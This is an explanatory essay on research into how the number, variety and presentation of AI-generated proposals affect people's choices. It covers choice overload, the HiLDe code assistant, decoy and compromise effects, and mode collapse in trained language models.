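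Published experiments showed 0.27 standard deviations more harm than unpublished ones, and older experiments showed more harm than newer ones. Striking results are easier to publish, so the early literature probably overstated the harm.

Experts and people who already knew what they liked gained from larger sets by 0.50 standard deviations relative to everyone else, which was the clearest psychological difference. Some of the individual experiments also compared an easy and a hard version of the same choice.

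| Choice | Effect of a larger set, easier version | Effect of a larger set, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | −0.36 (people with an ideal in mind) | 0.72 (people without one) |
| Chocolates | 0.08 (no time pressure) | 1.21 (time pressure) |
| Pencils | −0.12 (one feature to compare) | 0.81 (six features) |
| MP3 players | −0.28 (four features) | 0.54 (nine features) |

These experiments were small, and the one on time pressure had only 21 people in each version. But all four point in the same direction.

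### Why a second meta-analysis disagreed

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and concluded that large sets of options cause overload. It found four conditions that make overload more likely: the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. Once the analysis took these conditions into account, the overall effect of set size was significant.

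The two meta-analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Suppose half of all experiments use hard choices, where a large set of options causes a harm of 0.4, and half use easy ones, where it causes a benefit of 0.4. The average effect is zero, although the number of options matters in every experiment. With three hard choices for every easy one, the average would be a harm of 0.2. The average therefore depends on which experiments researchers ran, so a designer needs to know whether users face hard or easy choices.

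Zhang and Xu (2021) argue in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, and that the peak comes at different numbers for different people and tasks. This would explain why adding options can either help or harm. If the peak is 8 jams for a newcomer and 30 for an enthusiast, going from 6 jams to 24 will probably make the newcomer less satisfied and the enthusiast more satisfied. An experiment that includes both kinds of people could find no overall effect.

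Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for a curve of this kind by comparing experiments with different large sets, and found none. A single curve would fit badly if the peak moves from study to study. Zhang and Xu also argue that the particular pattern of conflicting results would be unlikely unless overload exists and its peak moves. Their analysis supports the existence of a peak, but a designer can't use it to find the peak for her tool.

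AI proposals look risky by Chernev and colleagues' four conditions. A programmer choosing between login functions is often in a hurry, may not know what she wants, and has to compare long pieces of code that differ in many ways. But the sets in this research are much bigger than most sets of proposals. The small sets typically had five or six options and the large ones 24 to 30. Even a small set here would be large for Gmail, so the jam study can't be used to decide whether Google should show one reply or three.

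### A test that can miss the harm

The usual experiments may also miss choice overload. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that most of them test for it by checking whether more people walk away from the large set than from the small one. But without overload, fewer people should walk away from the large set, because it is more likely to contain something they like.

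In the jam study, 12% of passers-by bought from the display of six. If people's opinions of different jams are independent, 24 jams are like four displays of six, and 40% should buy (1 − 0.88⁴). If only 20% did, more choice would look better by the usual test, even though only half as many people bought as expected. The independence assumption is unrealistic, as Dean and colleagues say, because someone who dislikes one jam may dislike them all. Still, the usual test makes harm very hard to detect.

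A stricter proposed test uses many different small sets. Suppose an email program shows people one or two of three possible replies. Each reply suits 20% of people and any two together suit 40%, so no one likes more than one, and all three should suit 60%. If only 45% of people pick a reply when they see all three, this is an improvement by the usual test, which compares 45% with 40%. The stricter test compares 45% with 60%, which shows that a quarter of the people who should have found a suitable reply sent none of them.

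Dean and colleagues tried this with options that were sums written out in words, plus a default that people could take without working anything out. The full set had 12 sums and the default, and each of the 78 small sets had one or two of those sums and the default. People took the default less often with the full set than they did on average with the small sets, so the usual comparison would have missed the overload. However, they took it more often with the full set than with some of the small sets, which shouldn't happen if extra options do no harm.

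More surprisingly, even with only two sums, people took the default more often than their choices with one sum implied they should. Some of the harm thus began at the second option, well within the number of proposals AI tools show. Dean and colleagues chose a setting that was likely to cause overload, so this doesn't show how common such harm is. The quality of the default matters too. They found no overload in another team's experiment with six lotteries, perhaps because its default was obviously worse than the lotteries. A programmer who can easily write the function herself has a good fallback, and may be quicker to give up on a panel of proposals than someone who can't.

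### One, three or six phrases in an email

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) reports the first experiment to vary the number of phrases an AI suggests. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In it, 156 people each wrote four short emails, with zero, one, three or six suggestions at a time. Each suggestion had up to four words and appeared in a list below the cursor when the writer paused.

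| Suggestions shown | Lists from which people accepted a phrase | Time to choose a phrase (seconds) | Accepted phrases that people edited | Time per email (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 196 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4 | 26% | 188 |
| 3 | 15% | 4.0 | 20% | 209 |
| 6 | 19% | 5.5 | 18% | 247 |

Longer lists made people more likely to find a phrase they wanted and less likely to change it afterwards, but they also made people slower. An email took 59 seconds longer with six suggestions than with one, an increase of almost a third. That difference and the one between six suggestions and none were statistically significant, but the smaller differences in total time were not.

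The arithmetic of Copilot's display rule shows why the extra phrases didn't save time overall. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs six seconds to type four words. Showing three suggestions instead of one raised the acceptance rate by five percentage points, which saves at most 0.3 seconds per list on average. Choosing took 1.6 seconds longer, so the extra phrases lost more time than they saved if people spent that extra time on more than about one list in five.

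The writers may not have wanted to save time, however. 62% said three suggestions was just right, compared with 44% for six and 34% for one. In open comments, 22% said the suggestions had inspired them, and 15% mentioned efficiency. Longer lists raised the acceptance rate more for writers whose first language wasn't English than for native speakers. With a single suggestion, non-native speakers were slightly faster than with none, while native speakers were slightly slower. Buschek and colleagues measured how people used the suggestions but not how good the emails were, so it isn't clear whether the extra minute improved the emails in a way readers would notice.

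People mostly chose from the top of the list. With three suggestions, they accepted the first 7.3% of the times it appeared, the second 5.6% and the third 4.0%. With six, the rate fell from 5.8% for the first to 1.6% for the fifth and sixth, and the top three made up 70% of all choices. The model listed its phrases in order of likelihood, so people may have picked the first phrase because it was the best or because they read it first. Only shuffling the lists could show which. If people chose from the top mostly out of habit, the lower half of the list added reading time but little real choice.

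The lists also contained just the model's most likely phrases. Buschek and colleagues note that they didn't choose these phrases to work together as a set, whereas Google's Smart Reply does this with its positive and negative replies. Six likely phrases often resemble one another, so the study is better evidence about adding similar proposals than about adding different ones.

### One, three or nine analyses of the same data

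A newer experiment comes closer to current AI agents. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people the results of an AI data-analysis agent. The participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. The agent had analyzed whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys are more likely to win fights.

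An analyst of such data has to make many choices, such as which other factors to control for and which statistical model to use. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses based on defensible choices that experts had made, with results ranging from a negative effect to a positive one. Each participant saw one analysis for one question and either three or all nine for the other, with half the participants in each group.

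Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then calculated how far each person had moved towards an extreme result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

Someone whose belief moves from 0 to 7 after seeing a result of 10 has given that result a weight of 0.7. People who saw several analyses gave extreme results 0.28 less weight than people who saw one, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of the nine results. They also spent 138 seconds longer on the results and reported more mental load, rating the task 0.67 points harder and the display 0.41 points harder on a nine-point scale. Two-thirds of participants still preferred the display with several analyses.

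In this comparison, the single analysis was always the one with the lowest or highest result, while the set of three always contained the lowest, the median and the highest. The experiment therefore shows that people who see the whole range are less likely to believe an extreme result. It doesn't show that three analyses are better than one typical analysis, which would have put people near the median straight away. But people shown only a typical analysis would not have learned that equally defensible analyses gave different results.

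That disagreement did surprisingly little to make people less certain. Those who saw several analyses gave only a slightly wider range of plausible answers, and even that difference was uncertain. One participant picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs. But few people would have thought of the alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific factor to add or a specific model to use. This supports the argument that people rarely ask for proposals they don't know exist.

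Going from three analyses to nine changed little. The weight on extremes fell by a further 0.08, but plausible values run from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.10. Participants took about 26 seconds longer and reported slightly more mental load, but these differences were just as uncertain. The researchers hadn't registered this comparison in advance, and each group had only 24 people. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Three analyses may well be as good as nine, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

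### Longer lists of code and drones

Programmers had long lists of suggestions well before language models. In *The Hidden Cost of Code Completion*, Jin and Servant (2018) studied logs from IntelliSense, a feature of the Visual Studio editor that lists the names a programmer might be about to type. The most common list length was one item, but 16% of lists had 250, the maximum. Programmers who picked something from a list of 250 typically picked around the fifteenth item. With longer lists, programmers took slightly longer each time and were more likely to choose nothing.

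Jin and Servant interpret this as a hidden harm of long lists, but we can't tell from the logs whether length was the cause. IntelliSense presumably produces a long list when the programmer has typed little and many names are still possible, so the name she wants is harder to predict however many items appear. Lists also pop up automatically, so a programmer who chose nothing may never have looked at the list. In the email experiment, where the researchers set the length of the list, longer lists made people more likely to choose something.

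An engineering study has a similar problem. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to pick the best drone from sets of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated designs. Accuracy differed with the number of designs, and they conclude that many designs overwhelm people. But each number came with a different task, and the tasks may have differed in difficulty. Guessing would also be right 50% of the time with 2 designs, 12.5% with 8 and about 6% with 16, so accuracy would fall even if people used the information equally well. Task order doesn't seem to explain the result, because half the engineering students saw the set of 16 before the set of 8 and did about as well as the other half.

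The study gives stronger evidence about how to present proposals, because the students judged the same designs in different formats. They were most accurate when they saw only performance figures. Adding a picture of each drone made them less accurate overall and drew them towards conventional, symmetrical designs, even when they compared only two drones. If people choose badly from eight proposals, a designer should therefore check what the display draws attention to before showing fewer.

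### Time, error and dissatisfaction

The best-established drawback of showing more proposals is the extra reading time. People took longer in the email and data-analysis experiments, and nothing in the rest of the evidence suggests otherwise. Even two extra seconds can be too many for a four-word phrase, but a longer delay may be worthwhile for a decision that matters. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, for example, spent over two extra minutes avoiding a mistaken conclusion.

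The evidence that more options cause worse choices is much weaker. Most choice-overload experiments measure how satisfied people are or whether they chose at all, and a choice between jams has no right answer to check against. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the quality of choices directly in a laboratory. People rated posters and later chose from sets of 6 to 24. Some sets contained only posters the person had rated highly, much like the sets a recommender or an AI's pre-selection would produce. Others contained only posters the person had given low ratings.

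People took 5.9 seconds to choose from the attractive sets, compared with 7.4 for the unattractive ones, and looked at a smaller share of the posters. As the attractive sets grew, the chosen poster fell further short of the best one available. With unattractive sets, the shortfall stayed about the same. Seo and colleagues conclude that people don't use the effort they save to choose more carefully. In a second experiment, bookmarking favourites first also made the final choice faster without making it better as sets grew.

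This is a plausible warning for AI tools, since people may skim a set in which everything looks good. But the best of 24 posters is usually better than the best of 6, so a person can fall further short of the best option and still end up with a poster as good as before, or better. Ratings also varied more than twice as much within the attractive sets, which left more room to fall short. The experiment had only 17 participants, and it shows more clearly that people missed better options than that they ended up with worse ones.

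In creative work, more options may even improve the result. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), people wrote very short stories with no AI idea, with one, or with the option of requesting up to five. Readers rated the stories written with one idea about 5% more novel than those written with none, and the stories written with up to five about 8% more novel. Ratings of usefulness, which included whether a story was fit to publish, were about 4% and 9% higher. The writers chose how many ideas to request and could stop when they had enough, which is easier than facing five at once. The study is therefore better evidence for offering more ideas on request than for showing more by default.

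Dissatisfaction does not always accompany the other effects of having more options. In an experiment reported in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), the number of options explained 25% of the variation in how confused people felt, 15% in how overwhelmed they felt and only 13% in how satisfied they were. People can also like a set of options that tires them, as most participants in the data-analysis experiment did, or enjoy choosing but like the result less, as Iyengar and Lepper's chocolate eaters did. A product team that only asks whether users like having more suggestions may miss both the extra time users spend and any change in the quality of their work.

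### An experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments separates the number of proposals from how different they are. The email lists grew by adding more of the model's most likely phrases. In the data-analysis experiment, the set of three analyses included the two most extreme of the nine, so it already contained most of the variety. If nine proposals do no better than three, people may be unable to handle nine, or the other six may offer nothing new, and these two explanations call for different designs.

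A better experiment would vary the number of options independently of how different they are. Each programmer could receive a private aim, such as helping website visitors who keep forgetting their passwords, and then choose from one, three or six login functions. Half the larger sets would contain near-duplicates and half would contain different designs. Average quality would be the same in every group, and the single function would be drawn at random from the same pool, so that the one-option group wouldn't see only the best or the worst functions. The order would be random, to separate the effect of position from that of quality. All the programmers could write the function themselves instead.

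The researchers would then test whether the finished function works and serves the aim, and record the time and the programmer's satisfaction separately. If a larger number of options does harm by itself, results should be worse with six options than with three, whether the options are varied or near-duplicates. If the problem is repetition, six near-duplicates should take more time and add little, while the varied sets should do better.

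Such an experiment would have to be large. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each, or 2,000 for the five groups. Testing whether the effect of the number of options depends on their variety takes about twice as many people in each of the four groups shown larger sets, for a total of about 3,600, unless each person does several tasks. The data-analysis experiment had 48 people, and the prediction-set study with distorted photographs had 2,751.

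## Whether differences between options improve the choice

The closest study to such an experiment is on film recommendation. *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction* (Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg, 2016) varied how different the films on a list were and compared short lists with long ones.

### Short, varied lists of films

A fair test has to make a list more varied without making its films worse. Willemsen and colleagues did this with matrix factorization, which uses many people's past ratings to work out hidden features of each film and each person's taste for those features. The system predicts a rating by multiplying each feature by the person's taste for it and adding up the results. Suppose there are only two features, and someone's taste for each is 0.5. Films that score 8 and 0, 0 and 8, or 4 and 4 all get a predicted rating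 of 4. A list with one film of each kind is more varied than a list of three films that all score about 4 and 4, but the predicted ratings are about the same.

In the first experiment, people found the more varied lists more attractive and easier to choose from. In the second, variety could raise their satisfaction with the film they chose, especially when the list was short. *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists* (Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues, 2011) had already found that people who saw more variety in a list had less trouble weighing one film's advantages against another's. This is a little surprising, because different options could be harder to compare than similar ones. Perhaps near-duplicates are also hard to choose between because people have no reason to prefer any of them.

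*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), a later summary of the research, describes the effect of list length. People saw only the film titles and had to hover over one to see its poster and other details, so the researchers could count how many films each person inspected. People put more effort into choosing from the top 20 films than from the top five. The extra effort made choosing harder and lowered satisfaction.

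The most useful comparison for a designer is with an ordinary recommender, which shows the films with the highest predicted ratings. Willemsen and colleagues found that people who chose from short, varied lists were just as satisfied with their choice and found choosing less effort. Equal satisfaction is still a good result, because a varied list usually leaves out some of the films with the highest predicted ratings, and people don't seem to have missed them.

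There are two reasons for caution. First, being satisfied with a film one has just picked isn't the same as enjoying the film. Second, the analysis used a structural equation model, which estimates a chain of links from what people see, through what they perceive, to how they feel. People were randomly assigned a list, but how hard they found the choice was not randomized, so the link between difficulty and satisfaction may not be causal. Someone might report both an easy choice and high satisfaction because she found a film she liked.

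There seems to be no direct replication, and related studies are less encouraging. In *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach showed 531 people lists of seven films or recipes. Variety had no significant effect on how easy the choice felt or how confident people were in it. There was a slight tendency for similar lists to feel harder with films, and the opposite tendency in one of the recipe studies. However, these lists were not tailored to individuals. Willemsen and colleagues' lists were, so their varied lists may have contained more films that the person wanted to see. In *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces*, 150 people chose recipes from a single list, a grid or several lists, and the layout made no difference to difficulty or satisfaction. That study varied how the options were arranged,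 so it is more relevant to display than to variety.

One experiment outside shopping and entertainment had nearly the right groups to test whether variety helps. Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human-AI tasks*, recommended strategies for the board game Risk to 60 people. Some people got the one strategy closest to their own style of play, some got several similar ones, some got three that included opposites, and the rest got every strategy available. The main findings were that conscientiousness affected which kind of system people preferred, and that people thought the system more intelligent and more usable when its suggestions matched their own strategy. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between groups of roughly one standard deviation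 or more. It also measured opinions of the recommendations, so it doesn't show whether variety helped anyone play better.

The finding about fit complicates the case for variety. If people judge a tool by how closely its suggestions match what they already had in mind, they may rate it lower for showing a proposal that would have taught them something.

### Whether people notice the variety

Hu and Pu's *Helping Users Perceive Recommendation Diversity* examines whether people can perceive the variety that designers build into a list. Most research doesn't test this and instead relies on a formula, usually intra-list similarity, which is the average similarity of all the pairs in a list. If three films have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the list scores 0.4. The difficulty is deciding what makes two films similar.

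Jesse and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. One compared the hidden features that matrix factorization finds in people's ratings. The other compared films by genre, and recipes by ingredients and instructions. For each measure, they asked people to rate the diversity of three lists, with low, medium and high similarity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Similarity of the list | Films, from ratings | Films, from genres | Recipes, from ratings | Recipes, from descriptions |
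|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.05 | 4.09 | 4.31 | 4.02 |
| Medium | 4.12 | 4.11 | 4.16 | 4.03 |
| High | 3.17 | 3.82 | 4.22 | 3.46 |
| People in the study | 223 | 55 | 195 | 58 |

The measure based on ratings worked for films but not for recipes. The one based on descriptions worked for recipes, but the differences for films were too small to be statistically significant. This may be partly because the genre study had only 55 people, and its averages were in the expected direction. The result is still odd, because people mentioned genre most often when asked how they had judged the films.

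Even where a measure worked, people noticed only the most repetitive list and saw no difference between medium and low similarity in either domain. This suggests that a designer gains a lot by removing near-duplicates and rather little by making the remaining options more different. It would be risky to rely heavily on this, though, because each level of similarity had only one list, and people may have reacted to something peculiar about that list.

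Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, avoided this problem by generating lists for each person from films or books they said they liked. The 216 participants saw three lists of eight side by side and ordered them from least to most diverse. The researchers made the lists with a greedy method that weighs relevance against variety, much like maximal marginal relevance, and changed the weight on variety from zero to full. Participants' orderings matched the weights in 62% of pairs of lists, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was only 70% even when one list had a low weight on variety and the other a high one.

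People were also better at perceiving differences when they could see the lists together. The correlation between the difference in weight and the difference people perceived was 0.30 for lists on the same screen and 0.26 for lists on successive screens. Dodeja and colleagues saw a more extreme version of the problem in a pilot test, where three people rated a strategy chosen to match their style and then its exact reverse. They gave the first an average of 6.3 out of 7 for fit and the second 5.4. The researchers then switched to showing the two side by side. Three people are too few to establish much, but a tool that shows alternatives one at a time may hide differences that would be easier to see side by side.

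Dokoupil and colleagues also found that people may confuse variety with irrelevance. They showed each person three lists made with the same weight on variety but different measures of it. People chose the genre-based list as the most diverse 101 times, the one based on plot summaries 72 times and the one based on ratings 43 times. Less relevant lists were more likely to seem diverse, and relevance predicted people's choices about as well as the best measures of diversity did. A designer who asks users whether a set of proposals looks varied could therefore favor tools that include proposals users don't want.

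People can benefit from varied options without noticing the variety. A video editor who sees one fast laptop and one with a long battery life gets the right one whether or not she would call the pair diverse. But the differences that matter in code can be hard to see, and a programmer may need them pointed out.

### HiLDe's explained alternatives

*Recommender Systems* (2023), an overview of the field, mentions a film study that similarly concluded that people given varied lists may need explanations of how the recommendations relate to their preferences. The code assistant HiLDe, described in *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), applies this idea to programs. It is meant for programmers who get reasonable-looking code and don't realise that the model made an important choice for them.

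A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning probabilities to many possible next tokens at each step. HiLDe keeps the most likely alternatives and generates the line that each would lead to. A second model then compares each line with the original, explains the difference, labels it significant, minor or incorrect, and scores its importance. HiLDe combines this score with the first model's uncertainty to highlight only a handful of places in the code. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because it is often high for trivial choices such as variable names and low for popular functions that are unsafe.

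Suppose a programmer is writing a function that registers a new user. The assistant scrambles the password with SHA-256, a fast method that makes stolen passwords relatively easy to guess. HiLDe highlights the name of the method. If she clicks it, she sees other methods with a short note on each, including scrypt, which deliberately requires a lot of computation to slow attackers down. If she picks scrypt, HiLDe rewrites the rest of the code to match. It generates ten continuations and keeps the one closest to the previous code, though it still sometimes undoes her earlier changes.

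Anaya González and colleagues compared HiLDe with a more conventional assistant that used the same code-writing model and let programmers step through up to five whole completions. Eighteen people, mostly students, did two short tasks with each assistant. The researchers picked tasks that tend to make models write insecure code, but didn't tell participants to focus on security and asked only for code they would be comfortable publishing.

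| | Up to five whole completions | HiLDe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 3.89 | 2.67 |
| Deliberate security repairs, all participants | 12 | 30 |
| Time before accepting a completion (seconds) | 36 | 76 |
| Time per task (seconds) | 396 | 515 |
| Confidence in the solution (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Programmers left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code with HiLDe than with the other assistant. They also took about twice as long to accept a completion and spent two more minutes on each task, though the difference in task time fell just short of statistical significance. They didn't report more mental load on average, but three found the highlights or alternatives overwhelming at times. They rated both assistants 3.8 out of 5 for control and found the alternatives about equally helpful. Their confidence was also the same, so a survey alone would not have revealed the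 improvement in their code.

Five of the 18 participants complained that the conventional assistant's completions were too similar to help them discover other approaches. One said "the logic was the same, only in different format". Five also took repetition as evidence that the code was right, and one of them concluded that the repeated pattern was "the only true way to do this". This misled them in the password task, where the conventional assistant suggested only SHA-256, without the random data that should be mixed into each password. Every solution written with that assistant was insecure. HiLDe included the safer methods among its alternatives.

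### Difference, explanation and placement

HiLDe offered alternatives that the other assistant didn't, explained them, and placed them at the point in the code where the choice arose. Because it made all three changes together, its better results may not be due only to the greater variety of its options.

The password task is the best evidence that differences between options improve the choice. Someone shown five completions that all used SHA-256 could not have chosen scrypt, however well the completions were explained, unless they already knew about it or looked it up.

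Other tasks suggest that programmers need the differences between options explained. One programmer looked through the conventional assistant's alternatives for reading a user's input, some of which were secure, and accepted an insecure one. He vaguely remembered hearing that the function was unsafe. Another picked a safer way of loading a file but said she still didn't know what it did. In these cases the options already differed in a useful way, but the programmers lacked a reason to care about the difference.

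Placement probably helps people notice that they have a choice. One participant opened the alternatives because the highlight made her suspect a security problem. But Anaya González and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain code gave no advantage by itself, so placement may be useful only when the alternatives are worth reading.

In a fourth change, the researchers slightly tuned HiLDe's instructions so that it would bring up security-related decisions. Its users therefore received something like a piecemeal security review, which the other assistant's users didn't. A single completion with the note "SHA-256 is too fast for storing passwords" might have prevented many of the same vulnerabilities without any alternatives. The longer reading time may also have helped, if people who spend 76 seconds looking at code find more problems in it regardless of what is on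 the screen.

In one of the study's tasks, checking that a file lies inside a permitted folder, the right option was missing. HiLDe users often chose an alternative that blocked one way of escaping the folder, but none blocked a second way, which uses a link to a file elsewhere. The only person who fixed the problem completely was using the conventional assistant, and did so after reading outside documentation. Choosing a better option from a list may have made the HiLDe users feel they had dealt with the problem, though the study didn't test this.

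### How an extra option can mislead

A useless option can waste a person's time or get chosen by mistake. Psychologists have found that an option can also affect what a person chooses even when they don't pick it.

In the *decoy effect*, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the existing option it resembles. Suppose 100 programmers choose between two login designs, each scored out of 10.

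| Design | Security | Convenience | Choices without the decoy | Choices with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password check | 5 | 8 | 50 | 42 |
| Emailed link | 8 | 5 | 50 | 56 |
| Emailed link that lasts all day and works on only one device | 7 | 4 | – | 2 |

The third design, the restricted link, is less secure and less convenient than the ordinary emailed link, so adding it gives nobody a reason to abandon the password check. Yet in this invented example, eight people switch from the password check to the ordinary link. The usual explanation is that people find it hard to weigh security against convenience but can easily see that the ordinary link is better than the restricted one, and they treat that as a reason to choose it.

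A set of proposals can easily take this form by accident. The set of two A's and one B, which did best in the earlier example about covering what a person might want, contains a decoy whenever one A is plainly worse than the other. If the two A's are equally good, people who want an A are more likely to split between them. HiLDe's illustration of the password task may also contain a decoy. Its alternatives to SHA-256 include MD5, a similar but even less secure method that could make SHA-256 look like the responsible choice. Programmers still wrote safer code with HiLDe, so any such effect was too weak to cancel the benefit of the better alternatives and their explanations.

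The decoy effect has a mixed record. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported it in 1982, and many later experiments found it too. But in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it mostly appears when numbers describe every feature of the options, and usually disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce the effect gave a reliable one. Huber and his colleagues replied that the effect depends on people noticing that the decoy is inferior and not having a strong preference beforehand, and that many of the failed tests didn't meet these conditions.

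If both sides are roughly right, the danger depends on how a tool presents its proposals. A programmer who reads three blocks of code may not notice that one is worse than another in every respect, in which case the decoy has little effect. If the assistant adds a table that scores each design for security and convenience, the comparison becomes as easy as in the original experiments. The table saves the programmer effort, but it also makes the decoy more likely to influence the choice.

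In the *compromise effect*, people favour an option because it is in the middle. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When they added a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the cheapest. If people had picked the camera they liked best, adding an expensive one could not have made the $240 camera more popular.

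This effect has held up better. A meta-analysis by Nico Neumann, Ulf Böckenholt and Ashish Sinha (2016) found it on average, though its size depended on the products and on how researchers set up the choice. People may also have a good reason to choose this way. The economist Birger Wernerfelt argued in 1995 that a shop's range gives customers information about what other people want, so someone who thinks her needs are average can sensibly take the middle option.

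That reasoning fails if the range doesn't reflect other people's needs. An AI asked for a "basic", a "standard" and an "advanced" login system will produce all three regardless of what programmers usually want, and it decides what counts as standard. If it adds a more elaborate system and drops the simplest, the old advanced version becomes the middle one, and the person may choose it believing she has made a moderate choice.

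Tests of either effect with sets of options composed by a language model are hard to find. Researchers on recommender systems, including Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig, have studied decoys in product lists and ways to remove them, but those products have fixed features such as a price or an interest rate. The experiment with several analyses of the same data comes close to testing the compromise effect. People who saw a low, a middle and a high result moved towards the middle. However, they were estimating a fact, so they may have been sensibly averaging the three results rather than showing an unjustified preference for the middle one.

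### Separating the causes

None of these studies can show whether differences between AI proposals are enough on their own to improve people's decisions. The film experiments isolate the effect of difference, but they measure satisfaction with a choice that is a matter of taste. The programmers in the HiLDe study made decisions that had better and worse answers, but the two assistants compared differed in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

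A fairer comparison would test HiLDe's features separately. Every programmer would get one piece of code with three alternatives. The experiment would randomly vary whether the alternatives were near-duplicates or different designs, whether they came with explanations, and whether they appeared at the relevant line or as whole completions, which gives eight groups. The same model would write all the explanations under the same instructions, without security hints that only some groups receive. An explanation of a near-duplicate would just say that it does the same thing, which could itself save time. A ninth group would see one piece of code with a warning about its main weakness and no alternatives.

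With 100 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could use the same 800 people to test the effects of difference, explanation and placement. It would need more people to test whether explanations help mainly when the designs differ, as the cases from the HiLDe study suggest.

Decoys need a separate test. Each programmer would have a stated aim that makes one of two designs the better choice. The tool would pick one of the designs at random and add a slightly worse version of it as a third proposal. If people choose the wrong design more often when the decoy resembles it, the decoy has done harm even though nobody picked it. For both experiments, the researchers might have to write the different designs by hand, because rerunning a model that suggests SHA-256 five times out of five won't produce them.

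## Whether current AI can supply proposals that really differ

A tool can show a few different designs only if its model produces them, but asking one model the same thing several times often yields near-duplicates. Code assistants have had this problem from the start. In the naming study, all eight students who saw Copilot's suggestions for one interface named it DataSource.

### Why repeated requests give the same answer

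After its initial training on a vast amount of text, a language model spreads its probability fairly widely over the possible answers. Developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant. One common step rewards the model for answers that people rate highly and penalizes it for moving away from its original probabilities.

A small bias in the ratings is enough to cause mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They looked at 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful.

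In their model, the reward is an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. Among equally good answers, training then turns an original probability p into one proportional to p^γ, where

γ = 1 + α/β

and β is the strength of the penalty. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6. If β is 0.2, a value made up for illustration, γ is 4. The table applies this to four equally good login designs.

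| Design | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Password check | 50% | 93.3% |
| Sign-in through another account | 25% | 5.8% |
| Emailed link | 15% | 0.8% |
| Fingerprint or face | 10% | 0.1% |

The chance that three requests return at least two different designs falls from about 85% before this training to 19% after it. The chance that a programmer who asks ten times sees the emailed link falls from 80% to 7%.

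Ratings are only part of the cause. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that this step can reduce variety more than ratings do. The paper studied Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. A version trained on answers from just two other models lost 62% of its original variety in meaning at the imitation stage and 4% more when it learned from preferences. Another version, trained on examples from more sources, lost 38% at the imitation stage and 23% at the preference stage.

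A third kind of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that passes tests. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out that every correct solution receives the same reward, so the training does nothing to preserve rare ones. If the model produces one solution slightly more often early on, training reinforces that solution more and makes it even more common. One small model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before such training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

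### How little the answers vary

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counted how many different answers models gave in ten attempts at requests such as "Tell me a riddle". Two answers counted as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new character names didn't count. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. A tiny model, Llama 3.2-1B, averaged 6.7, but many of its answers were poor, and it scored below GPT-4o on a measure that combined novelty with quality.

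Models have become far more capable since then, but repeating a request still adds little variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, problems with many correct solutions. The models were right 99% of the time on the first three levels of difficulty. But on problems with up to 355 correct solutions, each model's correct answers were about as varied as if there were fewer than 1.5 equally common ones. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. Eight attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred possible correct results, 512 attempts produced only one to four of them.

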